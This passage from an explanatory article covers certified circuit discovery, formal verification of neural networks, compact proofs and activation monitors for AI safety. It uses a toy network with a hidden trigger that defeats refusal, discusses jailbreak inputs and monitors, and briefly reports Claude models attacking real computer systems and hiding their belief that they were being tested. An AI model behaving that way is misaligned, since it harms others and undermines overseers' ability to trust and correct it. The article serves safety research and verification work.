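Verifiers normally work on one network, but checking a circuit against the full model involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input, and in the circuit's half, the components outside the circuit stay fixed at their replacement values. The verifier then checks whether the two halves' scores can differ by more than d.

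The patching-robustness check gives the two halves different inputs. The full model runs on an input z that can vary across the region, while the copy runs on x. Extra connections carry activations from the full model's components outside the circuit into the copy. A version with three branches checks both kinds of robustness together.

Joining the networks also helps the verifier find tighter limits. In the two-unit network with e = 0.1, u lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and 2v lies between 0 and 0.4. If we calculate limits for each score separately, the model's score is at least 0.5 and the circuit's is at most 1.1, so they might differ by as much as 0.6. But u has the same value in both networks and cancels when we subtract, so the difference is at most 0.4.

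The verifier in these experiments, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds that can track such relations. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a ReLU is active and one where it is not. The bounds may be wider than necessary but never too narrow, so a successful proof is reliable.

Like ACDC, the search works backward from the output, but it removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

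### What the proofs cost

Hadad and colleagues compared this search with an otherwise identical one that checked only the sampled images. Each search used three images of the same class or, for TaxiNet, a network for steering an aircraft on the ground, three images on which the network's error was small. The verifier then checked whether the circuits from the sampling search also stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

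| Task | Components in the model | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Size of certified circuit | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

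The certified circuits hold in 100% of cases because of how the search works, so their size is more informative. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. The sampling search took less than a second on average, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the longer search.

The certified MNIST circuits contained on average 4.1 neurons that the sampled circuits lacked, while the sampled circuits contained only 0.8 that the certified ones lacked. The search on samples could drop those 4.1 neurons because the circuit didn't need them for the three images, although it did for some nearby images. Unit v is similar because it is inactive on every harmful request without the trigger.

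The regions were small. On CIFAR-10, the largest allowed change was almost invisible. Larger regions required much larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed change on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits held throughout the larger region. On TaxiNet, doubling the allowed change left 7.9 of the 8 components in the circuit. Replacing a model with a circuit that contains nearly all of it is safe but has little benefit.

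For the classifiers, the tolerance in these results applies only to the difference between the scores that the model and the circuit give to the correct class. Another class could still overtake the correct one in the model or the circuit, so the certificate doesn't prove that they give the same label. On MNIST, the researchers also tried a requirement closer to what a safety verdict needs, which was that the circuit preserve half of the correct class's original lead over the runner-up. The sampled circuits then held in 73% of cases. The certified circuits took more time and were more than twice as large, with 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2.

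When the researchers used zeros or averages as replacement values, the circuits they found were patching-robust over the region in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the task. These percentages exclude cases where the final check ran out of time, including 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The certified searches took between 3 and 90 minutes. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, probably because replacement values from nearby images disturb the model less than zeros do.

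### From a small gap to a refusal

A limit on the difference between two scores says nothing by itself about refusal. Suppose, however, that a system refuses when its score is above 0, and that the model's score is within d of the circuit's throughout a region. If the circuit's score is above d throughout the region, then for every input z in it,

$$M(z)\ge C(z)-d>0,$$

so the model refuses too. This argument needs only half of the tolerance condition. It doesn't matter if the model refuses much more strongly than the circuit, because that can't cause false reassurance.

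Hadad and colleagues don't apply their method to refusal, but we can do so for the two-unit network. Let the region be all inputs within e of (1, 0) in each coordinate, with e at most 1. The circuit's score is $x_1$, which is at least $1-e$. The model's score is lower by 2v, and v is at most 2e, so the gap is at most 4e. The model's score is therefore at least

$$(1-e)-4e=1-5e,$$

which proves that the model refuses everywhere in the region if e is below 0.2.

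The model actually refuses throughout a larger region. Its score is lowest where both coordinates are highest, at $(1+e,\,e)$, and equals $(1+e)-2(2e)=1-3e$ there. This is positive when e is below 1/3.

| e | Circuit's lowest score | Largest gap | Lowest score proved for the model | Model's true lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
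| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The argument is conservative because it combines the circuit's lowest score, which occurs when $x_1$ is low, with the largest gap, which occurs when $x_1$ is high. At e = 0.3, the model refuses every input in the region, but the argument can't prove this. Like a sound slicer, the method proves only true conclusions, though it can miss some.

If e is 1, the region includes the harmful request with the trigger, (1, 1), where the circuit scores 1 and the model scores −1. No certificate with a tolerance below 2 is therefore possible, and a tolerance of 2 is too large to prove a refusal. The researcher doesn't need to know about the trigger to discover this mismatch, but the region has to contain the trigger. A certificate for e = 0.1 is correct but provides no evidence about the trigger.

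In a language model, the refusal score might be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". If a certificate guarantees that each of the circuit's logits is within d of the model's, the two scores can differ by up to 2d, so the circuit's score would have to be above 2d to guarantee that the model's score is positive. This would cover only the first token, and the rest of the response would need further proofs.

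For a single safety property, it would normally be better to verify the model directly. The joined network contains the full model, so a verifier that can handle the joined network can usually handle the model by itself. In the example, checking the model directly proves refusal up to e = 1/3, while the argument through the circuit proves it only up to e = 0.2. A certified circuit is more useful for checking many properties over the same region, since the match needs to be proved only once and the remaining work uses the smaller circuit. It can also help people understand how the model reaches its answers in that region.

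### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that passes their test, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- $n_1$ outputs $x_2$.
- $n_2$ and $n_3$ both output $x_1$.
- $n_4$ and $n_5$ both output $x_1\oplus x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.
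- $n_6$ always outputs 0.

The model combines all six outputs with ⊕ (XOR). Two equal values cancel, so the model outputs $x_2$. A circuit passes if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | it contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component makes it fail | $n_1, n_2, n_3$ |
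| Subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside it passes | $n_2, n_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no circuit with fewer components passes | $n_1$ |

The circuit $\{n_1,n_2,n_3\}$ fails if we remove any one component, but we can remove $n_2$ and $n_3$ together because they cancel each other out. The circuit $\{n_2,n_4\}$ contains no smaller circuit that works, but $n_1$ alone also works.

The paper's example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is $\{n_1,\dots,n_5\}$, but that circuit also meets the stricter local standard, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The full set of six is a better example, since $n_6$ can be removed.

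*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines the weakest grade. A binary search can find a circuit of this grade quickly. It removes half of the components, checks the result, and then removes more or restores some. It stops when it has two circuits that differ by one component, where the larger passes the check and the smaller fails.

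For a model with 72 components, this takes about seven checks. Considering each component once takes 72 checks. Repeating the process until no single component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but could take up to 2,628 checks. The CIFAR-10 searches averaged about 41 seconds per component, and at that rate 2,628 checks would take about 30 hours.

Removing components one at a time can still leave a circuit that is larger than necessary. In the XOR example, such a search removes $n_6$ but then cannot remove any of the other five, whatever order it uses, although $n_1$ alone would be enough.

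### When adding components cannot break a circuit

The search gets stuck because adding components to a circuit that passes can make it fail. Here, $\{n_1\}$ passes but $\{n_1,n_2\}$ fails. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail.

If the test is monotonic, one pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller circuit S that also passes, and let c be a component in C but not in S. The search kept c because the circuit at that point failed the test without it. But that circuit without c still contained all of S, so by monotonicity it would have passed, which is a contradiction.

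The researchers also give conditions that make a test monotonic. The circuit must match the model for every input in one region and every set of replacement values from a second region that includes the first. The replacement values must also be freely mixable, meaning that if the model can produce one component's value on one input and another component's value on a second, some single input in the region must produce both.

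When these conditions hold, adding component c to a circuit can't increase the circuit's largest gap from the model. Once added, c computes its own value instead of receiving a replacement. That value, together with the replacement values for the rest of the complement, is one of the combinations that the smaller circuit already had to pass with. The larger circuit therefore can't give any output that the smaller one couldn't.

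Without free mixing, the argument fails. Suppose two components both output x and the model subtracts one from the other, so its output is always 0. The empty circuit passes because both replacement values come from the same input, so both are x′ and still cancel. If we add one component to the circuit, that component outputs x while the other is still replaced by x′, and the result is no longer 0.

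Networks with several layers can rarely meet this condition. The first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so if we combine first-layer activations from one input with second-layer activations from another, there may be no input that produces both. Every such combination would come from some input only if the second layer's activations were constant over the region.

One could avoid this by letting each replacement value vary independently over a range that includes every value such mixtures could produce. The test would then be monotonic, but circuits would have to be larger to pass it.

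This weakens the claim that the circuits are minimal, but it doesn't affect the certificates of closeness, because the verifier checks each circuit directly. A safety argument can tolerate unnecessary components. However, adding a component to a certified circuit, even as a precaution, may invalidate its certificate.

### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary. To find the smallest circuit that passes the test, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are sets of components from which every passing circuit must include at least one. If the test is monotonic, we can check whether a set is blocking by removing it from the full model and running the test once on what remains. If that fails, every smaller circuit without those components fails too.

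Suppose a model needs component a and at least one of b and c. Then {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets. A passing circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set, which makes it a hitting set. The smallest hitting sets here are {a, b} and {a, c}, which are also the smallest circuits that pass.

This is true for any monotonic test. Suppose a circuit H includes a member of every blocking set but still fails. Removing all the components outside H leaves H, which fails, so the components outside H form a blocking set. But H includes no member of that set, which contradicts the assumption.

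Listing every blocking set would take too long, so the researchers list the small ones first and compute the smallest set that shares at least one member with each of them. If that set passes the test, no smaller circuit can pass. If it fails, its size is still a lower limit on the size of any passing circuit, because adding more blocking sets can't reduce the minimum size.

The MNIST test used blocking sets of up to three neurons and required thousands of checks per image, divided among 14 parallel processes. Some circuits from the one-pass search were exactly as small as the limit. But the limit depends on monotonicity, so it is only as reliable as the assumption about mixing.

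### Why this is hard to apply to language models

The networks in these experiments are tiny. The MNIST network has 10,479 weights and biases, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Hadad and colleagues say that the best verifiers now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but that transformers remain a major challenge. They expect their method to work on more networks as verifiers improve.

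A faster verifier would still need a mathematical description of the prompts it should cover. For images, a natural choice is the set of all images that differ only slightly from a given one at each pixel, because such small changes should preserve the picture's meaning. Text has no obvious equivalent. Most points in a region around the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens would correspond to no text, and a paraphrase of the same request could lie far outside that region.

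The number of possible prompts is finite but far too large to check them one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a single harmful request. A verifier could in principle cover many prompts together, but nobody knows how to precisely define the set of "all requests for help with a dangerous task". The verifier would also need a formal version of the harm predicate. A rule about the first token is easy to state, but it misses a response that begins with "Sorry" and then gives the dangerous information.

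Finding a small circuit is also hard in theory. Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons and distinguished local circuits, which match the model on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all inputs. Local and global circuits resemble dynamic and static slices, respectively. Even one of the simplest problems, finding a circuit below a given size that matches the model on one input, is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

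Some problems about circuits belong to an even harder class, $\Sigma_2^p$, whose problems typically involve two nested searches. For a global circuit, one search is for a suitable circuit and the other is for an input on which it fails. The problems remain hard for networks with only a few layers, and many remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier to analyze than the networks in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues think worst-case analysis is appropriate while researchers know so little about which problems are feasible. They also see the mixed results of existing search methods as a sign that the difficulty also arises in practice.

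A large circuit can still support a valid argument, so the results about size matter less for safety than they may appear to. Program slicers are similarly useful even though Weiser proved that none can always find the smallest slice, because a slice can be correct without being the smallest. Checking that the circuit matches the model throughout a region is the harder obstacle, since exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-hard.

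### Proofs built from an explanation

Researchers can also make verification easier by using what they have learned about a model's mechanism to shorten a proof about the full model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, whose task was to output the largest number in a list.

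The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four numbers per list, there are about 16.8 million lists, and each additional number in the list multiplies the total by 64. If a researcher has found that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, a proof can instead check the 2,016 pairs of different numbers to see how strongly attention favours the larger one, and calculate a limit on how much the rest of the list could interfere. This proof takes less computation, but the accuracy it proves may be lower than the model's real accuracy.

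*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance. The program checks everything it uses against the weights, so a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one or a proof that takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues found that the strength of the guarantee could therefore serve as a measure of how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* also lists two later papers that use the method and recommends it for evaluating explanations from any source.

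This has an advantage for safety because the conclusion is about the full model and doesn't depend on assuming that a circuit can replace it. But the guarantee in these experiments is for average accuracy, and a safety property would need a proof that covers every input in the set.

Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as small errors that accumulate and have no structure an explanation could capture. These errors may mostly cancel on a typical input, but without information about their directions, a proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way. In a network with several layers, the errors in one layer also affect the next.

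They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates that assume typical behaviour. This could work well for average accuracy, but it is riskier for a safety property, because an attacker seeking a jailbreak looks for an input on which the small errors don't behave typically.

The same difficulty appears in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo and colleagues, 2024), which proposes axioms that an explanation of a network should satisfy. One axiom requires each component of the explanation to match its counterpart in the network with small error. The paper points out that the whole explanation can still be inaccurate, because the components' errors can compound. If ten components are each wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the explanation could be wrong on 10%. The researchers also criticise interchange intervention accuracy for not directly testing whether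 internal representations are equivalent. They consider their axioms necessary, but possibly not sufficient in every case.

A proof can also cover the search for a circuit rather than the model. *Certified Circuits* uses randomised smoothing, which here means repeating the search on many versions of the discovery dataset, each with random deletions, and combining the results. If the results for a component are too evenly split, the method makes no decision about it. Otherwise, the decision provably stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from ordinary searches and worked better on unfamiliar data. This guarantee addresses variation between discovery runs, but it does not establish whether the circuit and the model agree on a new input.

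### Proofs, explanations and monitors

While this work on proofs continues, two leading AI companies have moved away from trying to explain their models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

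Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to detect by reading their output. Claude models have also done harmful things outside their intended tasks, including attacking real computer systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, and finding that out doesn't require a complete map of its mechanisms.

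The natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) is one tool for such questions. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

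Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Because written reasoning may become less revealing, Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

Monitors of this kind avoid the problem of substitution because they examine the full model while it runs. If a user types an unknown trigger, a monitor might detect its effect even if no search for a circuit would have found it. But a monitor works only once the prompt has arrived, so a developer can't use one to show before release that a model will refuse every prompt in some set. This is the best argument for continuing to work on proofs.

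Anthropic's change of direction weakens the case for compact proofs more than the case for the certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues. Compact proofs depend on a good explanation of the model, so they will be harder to extend if researchers remain unable to explain models completely. The verifier for certified circuits works directly with the weights, so no one needs to understand the model. Its main limits are the size of the network and the difficulty of describing the inputs.

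Both limits are less severe for a small monitor than for the language model it watches. A monitor that reads an activation vector and outputs a single score can be small enough for current verifiers, and its inputs are continuous, so a region around an activation is easy to define. A proof could show that small changes to the activation never switch off the alarm, but not that the monitor raises the alarm for the right activations.
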